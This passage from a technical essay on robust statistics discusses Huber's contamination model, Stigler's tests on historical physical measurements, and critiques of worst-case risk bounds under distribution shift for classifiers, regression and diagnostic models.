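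|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 5,000 | 500,000 |
| Half | 370 | 56,000 | 5.8 million |
| Nine tenths | 600 | 850,000 | 190 million |
| All | 630 | 1.6 million | 16 billion |

The final tenth of epsilon multiplies the sample size by more than 80 in the last column and adds about 5% in the first. The jump that Vallinayagam and colleagues prove concerns very small epsilon, and an analyst working with 1% would hardly notice it in this example. Contamination itself still raises the sample size from 83 to 630 at 1%.

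They also prove limits to the instability. If epsilon is at most a quarter of the total variation distance d between the two hypotheses, the required sample size is between order 1/d and order 1/d². Changing epsilon by an amount of order epsilon squared changes the sample size by at most a constant factor. Up to a constant factor, a test against total variation neighbourhoods of radius epsilon needs no more readings than a test against contamination at 2 epsilon.

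An analyst who knows only that epsilon lies between two values should design the test for the higher one, because the larger neighbourhood contains the smaller. If the lower value is true, the analyst collects more readings than necessary, possibly far more. An analyst who designs the test for the lower value when the higher one is true may get the wrong answer. In the example, such a test still treats each 3 as weak evidence for P1. If contamination has made 3s equally common under both hypotheses, this weak evidence can add up faster than the evidence from 1s and 2s, and the probability of wrongly choosing P1 then approaches 1 as the sample grows. A test designed for nine tenths of the true epsilon fails in this way in the last column of the table, but not in the first.

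Vallinayagam and colleagues compare their result with a 2024 paper on confidence intervals that adapt to an unknown epsilon, which also found that not knowing epsilon can greatly worsen statistical performance.

### Stigler's comparison with physical constants

Most studies of robust estimators relied on theory or simulation, in which the researcher chooses the contamination. Stigler (1977), in *Do Robust Estimators Work with Real Data?*, instead used old measurements of physical constants that scientists later determined much more accurately. His twenty data sets came from measurements of the sun's parallax (the angle used to calculate its distance) in 1761, the mean density of the earth in 1798, and the speed of light around 1880. He computed eleven estimators on each set, including trimmed means, M-estimators and adaptive estimators that adjust to the data, and compared the results with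 the modern values.

Light trimming did somewhat better than the mean, but the mean compared favourably with many of the newer estimators. This was awkward for researchers who had spent over a decade showing how badly the mean could fail.

Robust methods help with Henry Cavendish's 1798 measurements of the earth's density. The publisher Guilford reproduces the 29 readings from Stigler's paper, in multiples of the density of water. All but three are between 5.2 and 5.9, and the lowest is 4.07.

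| Estimator | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean | 5.42 |
| Mean without the two lowest and two highest readings | 5.46 |
| Clipped estimator, k = 1.398 | 5.46 |
| Median | 5.46 |
| Modern value | 5.51 |

The protected estimators remove a little under half of the mean's error, and the choice among them makes little difference. Dropping only the reading of 4.07 would bring the mean to 5.47.

Trimming or clipping does little to correct the error in Albert Michelson's 1879 measurements of the speed of light. DASL's *Michelson*, a page in an online library of teaching data, gives his 100 readings as Stigler reported them. Their mean is 299,852 kilometres per second and their median is 299,850. The true value, after corrections for measuring in air, is about 299,734.5, so the mean is about 118 too high. The readings have a standard deviation of 79, which gives the mean a standard error of about 8, so the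 error is about fifteen standard errors. Trimming or clipping moves the estimate by a few kilometres per second at most.

Something in Michelson's apparatus or method raised nearly all the readings, and contamination with a small epsilon cannot represent this. Suppose the assumed model is any distribution symmetric about the true value, so that half of its probability lies below that value. After contamination, at least (1 - epsilon)/2 of the probability must still lie below it. Only five of Michelson's 100 readings were below the true value, so epsilon would have to be about 0.9. If an analyst chose epsilon = 0.05 or 0.10 from Hampel's evidence, the actual error would far exceed the resulting bound, and, as with any shared offset, the analyst could not detect this from the readings.

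This also explains why the mean could do so well in Stigler's comparison. Hampel put its efficiency at between 80% and 93% for errors with tails like those Jeffreys found, so a perfect estimator would reduce its variance by at most a fifth. For Michelson's data, the squared offset is about 13,900 and the variance of the mean is about 62, so removing a fifth of that variance would reduce the total squared error by less than 0.1%. When biases are large, the ranking of the estimators depends mostly on which estimates happen to be shifted toward the true value. Stigler therefore considered the bias of his data sets as well as their departure from normality.

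### Replies and the realism of the worst case

One answer to Stigler is that he tested robust estimators on a task they weren't designed for. In 1973 Hampel distinguished three kinds of error: random errors, which classical statistics dealt with; systematic errors, which experimenters controlled to some extent through the design of the experiment, for instance by randomising the order of measurements; and gross errors, which robust methods were meant to handle. On this view, Michelson's offset was a systematic error to be addressed in the design of his experiment, and no way of averaging his readings could have removed it.

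Hampel also attributed the mean's good record to the common practice of throwing away stray readings before averaging. He thought any halfway reasonable rule of this kind would prevent the worst. If observers had already removed stray readings from some of the historical sets, the mean on those sets was in effect a robust estimator. Some stray readings survive in the published data, such as Cavendish's 4.07, so this cannot be the whole explanation. It is a better argument for protecting data that nobody inspects, and Hampel saw a growing danger in computers processing data that no competent statistician had looked at.

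The division of labour is a fair defence of the estimators, but epsilon still covers only one of the three kinds of error. A user needs to allow for all three to know how far the estimate may be from the truth. Box, in *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building*, defined robustness as insensitivity to departures "of a kind which occur in practice", and argued that statisticians should look beyond outliers and heavy tails to failures such as dependence between successive readings. By that standard, choosing the size of epsilon is less pressing than finding out whether contamination is the main problem with the data.

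Critics also found Huber's worst case artificial, because the least favourable distribution joins a normal centre to exponential tails. In the interview Huber called this an "unworthy objection". He argued that the formula does not matter if the least favourable distributions are realistic. He had later been pleased to find that they were often closer than the normal to the distributions of real data.

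He gave no data sets or measure of closeness, but that remark fits the other evidence. The large samples from astronomy and geodesy that Hampel cites, each with several thousand observations, have mildly long tails, as the least favourable distribution does. This resemblance makes the minimax estimator easier to defend, because it is then close to the best one for ordinary errors as well as for the worst case. The mildly long tails also explain Stigler's finding that light trimming helps a little.

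Huber's observation is about the shape of the errors around their own centre, while Stigler measured how far that centre was from the truth, so both can be right. An analyst can plot a sample to see whether its tails look more like Huber's curve or the normal one. Michelson's 100 readings form a fairly ordinary bell shape, but its centre is 118 kilometres per second too high.

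## Reading a worst-case guarantee for a predictive model

A lender that has fitted a model to past applicants may want a limit on its expected loss that holds even if future applicants differ. Huber's mixture can supply one. Let P be the distribution of past applicants, and suppose future applicants follow (1 - epsilon)P + epsilon Q, where the lender knows nothing about Q. The worst-case expected loss over all possible Q has a short formula, which makes most disputes about such guarantees easier to follow.

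### The average loss plus the largest loss

A share 1 - epsilon of future applicants comes from P, and on them the model has the same average loss as before. The rest come from Q. Their average loss cannot exceed the largest loss the model could have on any applicant, and a Q that puts all its probability on such an applicant reaches that maximum. Hence

worst-case risk = (1 - epsilon) × average loss under P + epsilon × largest possible loss

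*Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* proves this and notes that the field of imprecise probability has a matching formula, which it calls an upper expectation.

For a classifier, the natural loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The average loss is then the error rate, and the largest possible loss is 1 for any model that can be wrong. With epsilon = 0.1, a model with a 5% error rate has a worst-case risk of 0.9 × 5% + 10% = 14.5%, and a model with an 8% error rate has a worst-case risk of 17.2%. The formula shrinks every error rate by a tenth and adds the same 10 points, so ranking models by worst-case risk gives the same order as ranking them by ordinary error rate.

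The worst-case guarantee also gives no information about where a model is weak. Suppose that pensioners make up 5% of past applicants. One model is wrong about 5% of pensioners and 5% of everybody else, while another is wrong about every pensioner and right about everybody else. Both have a 5% error rate and, with 10% contamination, a worst-case risk of 14.5%. If half of the applicants at a new branch are pensioners, the first model's error rate is still 5%, but the second's is 50%.

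Widening the neighbourhood to a total variation ball does not change the order of the models. In the worst distribution, mistakes then replace a tenth of the cases, all of them correctly predicted, which gives the two models error rates of 15% and 18%.

### Losses with no upper limit

A model that predicts house prices can be wrong by any amount. If its loss is the absolute or squared error, the loss has no upper limit, so the worst-case risk is infinite for every model and every epsilon above zero. A lender therefore cannot use the guarantee even to compare two models.

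Chan and colleagues show that the worst case of an unbounded loss can be infinite even without contamination. They consider the distributions that could plausibly have produced a sample, as judged by the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the sample from each candidate. If the permitted divergence is r, these include distributions that move a share 1 - exp(-r) of the probability to any chosen point. For r = 0.01 that share is about 1%, which is enough to make the worst case infinite.

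Earlier methods mostly assumed that the data had a limited range. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* instead learns a region that holds most of the probability, called the bulk, and allows any contamination within it.

1. Split the data in two. Use one part to estimate a centre and a spread, and score every case by its distance from the centre relative to the spread.
2. Use the other part to find a score below which at least a share 1 - gamma of P lies, with confidence 1 - delta. With m cases, the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality limits the error in all the sample proportions at once to the square root of log(2/delta)/(2m). For 3,000 cases and delta = 0.05 this is 0.025, so a region that must hold 95% of P has to extend to the 97.5th percentile of the scores.
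3. Apply the worst-case formula, with the average loss inside the bulk and the largest loss inside the bulk.

Suppose the outcomes are standard normal, the model always predicts 0, and the loss is the absolute error. The ordinary expected loss is 0.80. The bulk runs from about -2.24 to 2.24, and the average loss inside it is 0.75. For epsilon = 0.1, the worst-case risk is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 2.24 = 0.90. The original formula would give infinity because the absolute error has no upper bound.

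This figure leaves out everything beyond the bulk. The full guarantee adds a term for the tail, which depends on the size of the losses under the future distribution. In one version, the term is the root mean square loss under that distribution, multiplied by the square root of the share of probability outside the bulk. If gamma is 0.05 and a tenth of future cases are contaminated, the multiplier lies between 0.21 and 0.38, depending on how much of the contamination falls outside the bulk. But distant contamination can make the root mean square loss arbitrarily large, and the paper acknowledges that the training data generally do not reveal its size. The finite figure therefore rests on an assumption, which may well be reasonable for house prices, that very distant cases will do limited harm.

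In a simulated stock-control problem from the paper, a shop had to order five products before knowing the demand, and between 0% and 20% of the test cases contained sudden surges. The method gave the best trade-off between average cost and its variability when there were surges, but a large epsilon made the orders too cautious when there were none.

In an experiment with real Californian house prices, the researchers trained linear models on the eastern half of the locations and tested them on the westernmost fifth, leaving out the band between. The errors below are in dollars.

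| Training method | Mean absolute error | Mean error in the worst 2% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on the absolute error | 127,000 | 277,000 |
| Worst subpopulation (CVaR) | 130,000 | 272,000 |
| Wasserstein ball | 123,000 | 265,000 |
| Contamination inside the bulk | 107,000 | 239,000 |

The researchers had put some knowledge of the change into the method. They used one region for a house's features and a separate interval for its price, because a single joint region could have built in the eastern relationship between the two. They also chose epsilon by holding out blocks of locations within the east. The paper states that data from P alone cannot identify future contamination, and it treats epsilon as a choice of how much caution to apply.

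The third experiment used a linear classifier on fixed text features to recognise toxic comments in the CivilComments dataset. The paper reports accuracy overall and in the worst of 16 groups, each combining an identity with a label.

| Training method | Accuracy, all comments | Accuracy, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 2.2% |
| Worst subpopulation (CVaR) | 83.5% | 23.0% |
| Chi-squared ball | 79.8% | 24.7% |
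| Worst mixture of the known groups | 77.0% | 45.6% |
| Known groups plus contamination in the bulk | 82.8% | 51.6% |

Adding the contamination term raised accuracy in the worst group by 6 points, and overall accuracy by almost as much. Keeping only the bulk of the data, without the contamination term, gave no improvement. But methods that used group information did about twice as well in the worst group as those that did not, so most of the gain came from specifying which mixtures might change.

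### What a divergence ball allows

Much of the work on worst-case training replaces contamination with a divergence ball, the set of future distributions Q whose divergence from P is at most a fixed amount. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, for example, is the average under Q of the logarithm of the density ratio of Q to P. Like the set of subpopulations, a Kullback-Leibler ball contains only reweighted versions of P, so the worst-case risk can be finite even when the loss is unbounded.

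For error rates, however, it has the same defect as the contamination formula. The most damaging reweighting raises the weight of every mistake by one factor and lowers the weight of every correct prediction by another. If the ordinary error rate is p, the worst-case error rate q is the solution above p of

q log(q/p) + (1 - q) log((1 - q)/(1 - p)) = radius

or 100% if the radius is at least log(1/p). The next table gives the solutions for three models.

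| Radius | Ordinary error 5% | Ordinary error 8% | Ordinary error 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8% | 12% | 26% |
| 0.1 | 17% | 23% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 45% | 66% |
| 1 | 56% | 64% | 86% |
| 1.61 | 73% | 82% | 100% |

The last entry is an example from Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*. If a model is right 80% of the time, a ball of radius log 5 (about 1.61) and the set of subpopulations with a share of at least 20% both contain a distribution made up entirely of its mistakes. This holds for any classifier with a 20% error rate, whatever its mistakes are.

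The models keep their order in every row. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved that the order never reverses when the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise and the neighbourhood is a ball defined by an f-divergence. The f-divergences include the Kullback-Leibler and chi-squared divergences. If a model's worst-case risk is below 1, that risk is lower than another model's exactly when the model's ordinary error rate is lower. Once the worst-case risk reaches 1, every model with a higher error rate also has a worst-case risk of 1. A developer who chooses between versions of a model by worst-case error will therefore pick the version with the lowest ordinary error.

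Training, however, needs a smoother loss than a count of mistakes, and Hu and colleagues have two results about it. The first assumes unlimited data, a model that can represent any function, a differentiable f and a standard type of classification loss. Minimising the worst-case risk then gives the classifier that is already best for the training distribution. The second allows limited data and restricted models with a single numerical output. Any solution of worst-case training is then also a solution of ordinary training with a steeper loss, which reacts more strongly to badly predicted cases. This makes the model more sensitive to outliers and does not necessarily reduce mistakes after the distribution changes.

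Hu and colleagues summarise this by writing that the method "just ends up giving a classifier that exactly fits the given training distribution". The theorems do not prove this for restricted models. A steeper loss can lead to a different classifier, as it did on CelebA. There, worst-case training helped the worst group after the researchers tuned it with group labels.

The theorems depend on the freedom to give each case its own weight. Hu and colleagues therefore ask the user to sort the data into groups and let only the groups' shares change. Under a chi-squared limit delta that is not too large, the worst-case risk becomes

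ordinary risk + √delta × standard deviation of the risk across groups

where each group counts in proportion to its size. This separates the two lending models with the same 5% error rate. With pensioners as a group and delta = 0.5, the even-handed model stays at 5%, while the model that fails all pensioners rises to 20.4%, because the limit allows the share of pensioners to grow from 5% to 20.4%.

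The experiments compared the three kinds of training with linear models on eight datasets, in twelve combinations of dataset and grouping. Worst-case training over individual cases had a higher ordinary error rate than ordinary training in all twelve, and its worst-case error over the groups was higher in nine and lower in two. Training against changes in the groups' shares had a lower worst-case error over the groups than ordinary training in eleven, but a higher ordinary error rate in most of them. The test used the same groups and the same limit as the training, so it shows that the method achieves its aim, but not that real shifts follow the groups.

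### The objections

The critics' complaint has three parts, and they are easier to judge separately.

Contamination and divergence balls limit how far the joint distribution of the model's inputs and the outcome can move, but they don't specify which variable changes. Thams and colleagues write that measures of this type "often reduce to only considering the distribution of the loss itself". Averaging the worst 20% of losses, for example, requires no knowledge of income, age or any other fact about the applicants. A lender who learns that the worst-case error rate is 14.5% cannot tell from that figure alone whether to worry about pensioners, a recession or a new application form.

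The guarantee also doesn't specify a mechanism, the process by which one variable depends on others. Real changes often alter only one such process. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, object that earlier formulations "cannot express finer-grained shifts" that separate a population's characteristics from the decisions people make about it. They wanted to know how a real diagnostic model would perform if doctors ordered tests differently. When they let the distribution of all the patient features change, the worst 60% of the sample had a very different age distribution from the actual patients. A hospital's new rules on testing would not change its patients' ages, so this worst case did not show how the model would perform under such rules.

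Duchi and Namkoong tried to connect the ball to causes of distribution change. One can describe any distribution in the ball as the result of changing the distribution of some hidden variable, but they call this correspondence "essentially tautological" and leave open what form such changes take.

The remaining objection is that the radius is hard to interpret. A Kullback-Leibler radius of 0.1 is large enough to shift a normal variable by 0.45 standard deviations, or to raise the frequency of an event from 20% to 40%. A doctor could have an opinion about either change, but hardly about the number 0.1. The size of the worst subpopulation, given as a percentage, is easier to understand but can also mislead. Thams and colleagues write that choosing a plausible size "is often non-obvious". In their laboratory-testing example, 20% seems harmless, but it allows for a hospital that tests every healthy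 patient and no sick ones.

The philosophers Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, offer a way to check whether a claim of robustness is complete. They complain that researchers in machine learning have left the term "entirely context dependent or simply left vague", and they define it as a relation with four parts. The target is the thing that should stay stable. The modifier is the thing that changes. The domain is the range of changes considered, and the tolerance is the largest acceptable effect on the target. The guarantees discussed so far look like this when set out in that form:

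| Claim | Target | Modifier | Domain | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The model is robust" | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Contamination bound for a classifier | Error rate, now 5% | Distribution of future applicants | All mixtures with epsilon up to 0.1 | 9.5 points |
| Divergence bound for a classifier | Error rate, now 20% | Distribution of future applicants | Reweightings of P within radius 1.61 | 80 points |
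| Huber's bound for a weight | Variance of the estimate, 1.047 on clean data | Distribution of the readings | Symmetric contamination up to 5% | 0.209 |

Only the bare claim of robustness fails the test outright. A contamination bound specifies all four required items, and so does the divergence bound, although its tolerance of 80 points makes it worthless. Freiesleben and Grote's requirement is therefore a good objection to loose talk about robustness but a weak one to a properly stated worst-case bound.

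Their definition also requires the changes in the domain to be relevant ones, chosen by the user to suit the context, and this condition is harder to meet. They argue that universal domains "generally make little sense", since some distribution will always defeat any given model. The contamination neighbourhood allows any distribution for a share epsilon of the cases and leaves the rest unchanged. It is therefore relevant to a lender who expects a small number of applicants of an unknown type, but not to one who expects every applicant's income to fall by a tenth.

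Freiesleben and Grote also distinguish robustness from uncertainty estimates, which weight each scenario by its probability. A robustness claim treats every scenario in the domain equally, and a single bad scenario refutes it. They think this is often unavoidable, because nobody has the information to assign probabilities to the distributions a model might encounter. The 14.5% is therefore an upper bound on the error rate, and a reader cannot infer from it how likely an error rate of 12% is.

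### The same objections applied to Huber's estimator

Thams et al. and Subbaswamy et al. criticise the neighbourhoods that researchers now use for predictive models, and Freiesleben and Grote criticise vague language. Huber's estimator of a single quantity is a different case, and some of these objections apply to it more than others.

The neighbourhood does not specify which variable contains errors, which matters little when there is only one. The laboratory records only a weight, so any error is in that weight. With many inputs the omission matters more, since the errors could be in the inputs, the outcome or both.

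The missing mechanism matters less to the laboratory than to the lender. The laboratory wants to know only the weight, so the analyst can limit the influence of bad readings without explaining them. The lender's unknown applicants are future customers, and the model's mistakes about them cost money. At epsilon = 0.05, the worst-case variance of Huber's estimator is 20% above its variance on clean data. For a classifier that is wrong 5% of the time on clean data, the worst-case error rate is 9.75%, almost double.

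In Huber's problem, epsilon is a share of readings, which an audit can estimate if the errors are visible. The lender can audit past files but not future ones. Misjudging epsilon by a factor of two hardly affects the performance of Huber's estimator. For a classifier's error rate, epsilon doesn't change which model comes out best, but the worst-case bound rises almost in proportion to it.

Worst-case reasoning favours Huber's clipped estimator over the mean, but it doesn't help choose between classifiers, because they all have the same maximum loss of 1 on a bad case. With bulk-calibrated sets, the worst case does differ between models that predict house prices. Inside an ellipsoidal bulk, a linear model's largest absolute error grows with the size of its weights, so the formula favours models whose predictions change less when the inputs change.

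Whether the worst case is plausible is also a question for Huber's bound, which, like the lender's, gives no probability for any contaminating distribution. Huber's bound also excludes a common offset, such as the one that spoiled Michelson's measurements. Huber can argue that his least favourable distribution looks like real data, but the lender's worst case, in which a tenth of all future applicants are identical copies of the one the model predicts worst, does not.

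### Protection against changes nobody has foreseen

Duchi and Namkoong defend the unspecified neighbourhood on practical grounds. Adapting a model to a known future population requires data from that population, or at least a description of it. But future distributions, they write, "are usually unknown before test time", so nobody can collect data from them, and the developer may not know enough to specify the change. Thams and colleagues, though critics of this approach, warn that if the changes a user specifies leave out an important real one, the resulting worst-case loss may be too optimistic.

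Duchi and Namkoong prove that minimising the worst-case risk over a divergence ball is the same as controlling the upper tail of the losses under P. The guarantee can therefore also be read without reference to the future, as a measure of how badly the model does on its hard cases, and anyone can check it on existing data.

For the lender's hundred cases, 95 with a loss of 1 and five with a loss of 20, the average loss is 1.95 and the standard deviation is 4.14. If a chi-squared ball is defined so that a radius of 0.5 limits the variance of the density ratio to 1, the worst-case risk at that radius is the average plus one standard deviation, or 6.09. This is also the average loss when the five unusual cases carry 27% of the weight instead of 5%. A loan officer can therefore discuss the radius by asking whether a quarter of next year's applicants could be like these five. This interpretation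 applies only to this model and these losses, and for error rates it again treats all mistakes alike.

They tested the idea on a simulated change that was not specified in training. The model had to assign cases to one of two classes using five inputs, and it was trained on 100 cases, a tenth of them wrongly labeled. After training, they gradually rotated the true boundary between the classes until it had reversed. Ordinary training had the lowest average loss when the boundary stayed in place, and the most cautious version of worst-case training had the lowest when the boundary had rotated a long way. This supports the claim that protecting against an unspecified change can help when the rule linking inputs to classes changes. But the experiment used hinge loss, which grows with the confidence of a wrong prediction, so a model that makes less extreme predictions will have a lower loss after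 a reversal even if it makes as many mistakes.

Duchi and Namkoong write that the method does not guarantee better results than ordinary training for changes other than the worst one. They regard the right choice of divergence and radius as an important open question, and suggest two rules of thumb. A developer can sort the training data by outcome into five groups, hold back a fifth of each, and choose the settings that do best on the worst held-back group. If a small dataset from a worse-than-average population is available, the developer can use that to choose the settings instead. Both rules rely on a guess about which cases might become more common, so a developer who wants protection against an unspecified change still needs some idea of a specific one to set the radius.

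Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that reweighting data from an emergency department, whatever the radius, cannot show how a model will perform in intensive care, where some events occur that never occur in an emergency department. The contamination neighbourhood does include such events, so its worst-case risk includes the term for the largest possible loss.

Chan and colleagues respond to the criticism that worst-case methods are too pessimistic by attributing the pessimism to the lack of any assumption about the clean distribution. Their confidence intervals make no such assumption, and without one, no method can dismiss an extreme value.

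Suppose the analyst knows that clean readings are normal with standard deviation sigma, and that the recorded distribution, which is normal with mean 10 grams, lies within a total variation distance of 0.05 of the clean one. The clean mean can then differ from 10 by at most 0.125 sigma, and predicting 10 for a new clean reading has a worst-case expected squared error of 1.016 sigma squared. Without the assumption that clean readings are normal, the worst-case error is infinite for the same data and the same 0.05 bound.

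This is enough for problems like Huber's, where the contamination affects the data and the analyst cares about the clean distribution, but it only partly helps the lender. An assumption about past applicants can rule out absurd candidates for P, but it cannot prevent new kinds of applicants from arriving once the model is in use, and the losses on those applicants count in full. The assumption also has to be credible. Chan and colleagues observe that researchers in distributionally robust optimisation usually leave the distribution arbitrary because any structure may be hard to justify. A normal curve describes fifty weighings reasonably well, but nobody has an equally simple family of distributions for loan applications or online comments.

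## Specifying what changes

A hospital that buys a diagnostic model often knows something about how it differs from the hospital where the developer trained the model. Its doctors may order fewer laboratory tests, or its patients may be older. Contamination neighbourhoods and divergence balls cannot express this knowledge, whatever their radius, and critics object to them for this reason. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2026) explains that a ball large enough to cover the relevant changes may contain others that the process behind the data could not produce, while a smaller ball may omit relevant ones. The alternative is to describe the change first and take the worst case only over versions of that change.

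### From a list of variables to a set of distributions

Thams and colleagues illustrate their method with a model that predicts whether a patient has a disease. The model uses the patient's age, whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test, and the result if there was one. The order is informative even without the result, because doctors mostly test patients they suspect of being ill. The model therefore relies partly on doctors' habits, which vary between hospitals.

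An analyst can build the set of allowed distributions in six steps.

1. List the variables: age, disease, test order and test result.
2. Write their joint distribution as a product of mechanisms, one for each variable given its causes: P(age) × P(disease | age) × P(order | age, disease) × P(result | order, disease).
3. Decide which mechanisms may change. Here only the doctors' ordering may change, while the patients and the test itself stay the same.
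4. Describe the change with a few parameters.
5. Limit the parameters in units that a doctor can judge, such as the percentage of patients tested.
6. Find the worst values within the limits, and show the doctor the resulting loss together with the testing rates that cause it. If the doctor thinks these rates are impossible, tighten the limits and search again.

For the fourth step, Thams and colleagues change the log-odds of testing. The log-odds of a probability p is log(p/(1 - p)). It can take any value, so adding a number to it always gives the log-odds of another valid probability. Adding 1 raises a probability of 27% to 50%, and a probability of 50% to 73%. The analyst adds delta0 to the log-odds for every patient and a further delta1 for sick patients only. The original testing probabilities can depend on age and disease in any way, because only the change needs a simple form.

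The factors have to follow the causal order. In an example from Thams and colleagues, an analyst writes the same distribution as P(disease) × P(order | disease) × P(age, result | order, disease) and then changes the factor for test ordering. The formula still gives a worst-case loss, but the change also alters the patients' ages, which a new testing policy would not do.

### Three rounds with an expert

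Thams and colleagues work through a simplified version without age. Half the patients are sick, and doctors test 73% of the sick and 27% of the healthy. Results are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0.5 for sick patients and -0.5 for healthy ones. A model trained on these data classifies every untested patient as healthy, and every tested patient as sick unless the result is below -1. It is therefore right about 93% of the tested sick, 31% of the tested healthy, all of the untested healthy and none of the untested sick. Its accuracy is

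0.5 + 0.467 × (share of the sick who are tested) - 0.346 × (share of the healthy who are tested)

Accuracy is 75% at the original testing rates. It rises when doctors test more sick patients and falls when they test more healthy ones, so without any limit the worst policy is to test every healthy patient and no sick ones. The table gives the worst case for several sets of allowed changes.

| Allowed change in testing | Healthy tested | Sick tested | Worst-case accuracy |
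|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 73% | 75% |
| Any | 100% | 0% | 15% |
| Worst 20% of each disease group | 100% | 0% | 15% |
| Worst 60% of each disease group | 45% | 55% | 60% |
| delta0 free, delta1 between -1 and 1 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| delta0 between -1.05 and 1.05, delta1 = 0 | 11% | 49% | 69% |

The two rows about the worst part of each disease group use the method of Subbaswamy and colleagues, which looks for the subpopulation of a given size with the highest expected loss while keeping the proportion of sick patients fixed. Doctors tested 27% of the healthy patients and left 27% of the sick untested, so any subpopulation smaller than 27% can consist entirely of healthy patients they tested and sick patients they didn't. The 20% subpopulation therefore gives the same absurd hospital as having no limit on size, one where doctors test every healthy patient and no sick ones.

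An expert can rule out this case by limiting delta1, the parameter that controls how differently doctors treat the sick and the healthy. If delta1 must lie between -1 and 1, the worst case is a hospital that tests nobody. If the expert rejects that too, the analyst can set delta1 to zero and let the overall testing rate move by at most 20 percentage points. The worst case is then a hospital that tests 30% of its patients instead of 50%, where the model's accuracy is 69%.

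The general neighbourhoods give much looser bounds for the same change. The share of healthy patients who are tested falls from 27% to 11%, so a contamination neighbourhood must have an epsilon of at least 0.58 to include the new distribution. Its worst-case accuracy is then 32%. The total variation distance between the old and new distributions is 0.20, and a ball of that radius has a worst-case accuracy of 55%. Knowing that only the testing policy will change, and in what way, raises the guaranteed accuracy from 55% to 69%.

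The 69% holds only under the expert's restrictions, so its reliability depends on the expert's judgement. A hospital that screens every patient on admission is realistic, but the last row of the table does not cover it. The model's accuracy there would be 62%.

### Searching over many parameters

An analyst can plot the loss over two parameters and look for its highest point, but needs a search method when there are dozens. One option is to estimate the loss by weighting each training case by the ratio of its density under the changed distribution to its density under the training distribution. These estimates become very noisy when some weights are large, and finding the parameters that maximise them is in general a hard optimisation problem.

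Thams and colleagues instead approximate the expected loss near the training distribution by a quadratic:

loss after the change ≈ current loss + gradient × delta + ½ × curvature × delta²

When every patient's log-odds of testing change by the same delta, the gradient is the covariance between the loss and the test order within each disease group, averaged over the groups. The curvature is a similar covariance. Both can be estimated from the training data without reweighting. In the testing example, the accuracy is approximately 74.8 + 2.4 delta - 3.7 delta² per cent. At delta = -1.05 the formula gives 68.2%, against a true value of 68.8%. At delta = -3 it gives 34%, against a true value of 55%, so it is useful only for fairly small changes. Thams and colleagues bound the approximation's error by half of delta squared times the most that the curvature's covariance changes between the training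 distribution and the shifted one.

When there are several parameters and the length of the vector they form is limited, standard algorithms can quickly find the worst case of the quadratic. This approximation also has less random error than the reweighted estimate when the change is large. For example, if the loss is a standard normal variable and the change moves its mean by 2 standard deviations, the variance of the reweighted estimate is about 924/n, and that of the quadratic is about 81/n.

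Their main experiment, from 2022, used a classifier that predicted a person's gender from a photograph. They generated artificial faces from a chosen distribution of attributes such as baldness, glasses and lipstick, so that they would know the true effect of every change. The change had 31 parameters, one for each attribute under each combination of its causes, and the length of the parameter vector could be at most 2. The results below are averages over 100 simulated validation samples.

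| | Quadratic approximation | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| True accuracy under the worst change found | 87.4% | 88.9% |
| Accuracy that the method predicted for that change | 86.3% | 82.1% |
| Search time | 0.01 seconds | 2.14 seconds |

The quadratic found the more damaging change in 96% of the simulations. In one typical simulation, its change did more damage than any of 400 random changes of the same length. The changes are easy to describe. In that simulation, the share of older women who are bald rose from 4.7% to 10.9%, and the share of young women wearing lipstick fell from 92.4% to 86.8%. This suggests that the classifier relied on hair and lipstick.

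The drop of 3.8 points depends on the limit of 2. With a limit of 8, the average drop was 23 points. A parameter vector of length 2 means little to most people, so an expert would have to judge the resulting percentages instead. The method also represents only changes in the attributes, so it would miss a new camera that altered every photograph while leaving the people the same.

The worst change depends on the loss as well. In *Decision-Focused Evaluation of Worst-Case Distribution Shift*, Ren, Byun and Wilder (2024) describe an emergency department that must ration a treatment. Some patients have outcomes that are hard to predict, but they almost never need the treatment. Others have outcomes that are easier to predict, but they differ a lot in how much they need it. Predictive accuracy is lowest when the department is full of the first kind of patient, for whom any allocation is nearly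 as good as any other. Allocating the treatment well would be harder with many patients of the second kind. In their experiments on real data, the worst changes by one measure often differed substantially from the worst by another.

### Letting one part of the distribution vary

Some methods specify which variable's distribution may change but not how. In a marginal shift set, the distribution of the inputs may vary while the distribution of the outcome given the inputs stays fixed. In a conditional shift set, one variable's distribution given others may vary. Subbaswamy and colleagues cover both by asking the user to sort the variables into three groups: "immutable" variables, whose distribution stays fixed; "mutable" variables, whose distribution given the immutable ones may change; and the rest, whose distribution given the first two groups stays fixed.

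Their method selects the worst subpopulation using only the mutable and immutable variables. Two patients with the same values of these variables have the same chance of selection, even if the model is right about one and wrong about the other. The worst subpopulation therefore can't consist only of the model's mistakes unless these variables identify them. This avoids the main defect of a ball around the joint distribution.

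They tested this with a model for diagnosing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, trained on data from one hospital's emergency department. Doctors there ordered a particular test for 11% of patients. At a second hospital in the same network, with similar patients, the rate was 23%. Among subpopulations of the first hospital's data in which 23% of patients had the test, the one where the model was least accurate made up 39% of the data. The model's accuracy at the second hospital was lower than at the first and roughly equal to the estimated accuracy for this subpopulation, well inside the estimate's 95% confidence interval.

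This is a check on new data, which is rare for a worst-case method, but it involves only one pair of hospitals, and the researchers chose a second hospital that differed from the first mainly in the variable under study. Accuracy is also a weak measure of harm here, because only 2.1% of the patients had sepsis, so a model that never diagnosed it would have been about 98% accurate.

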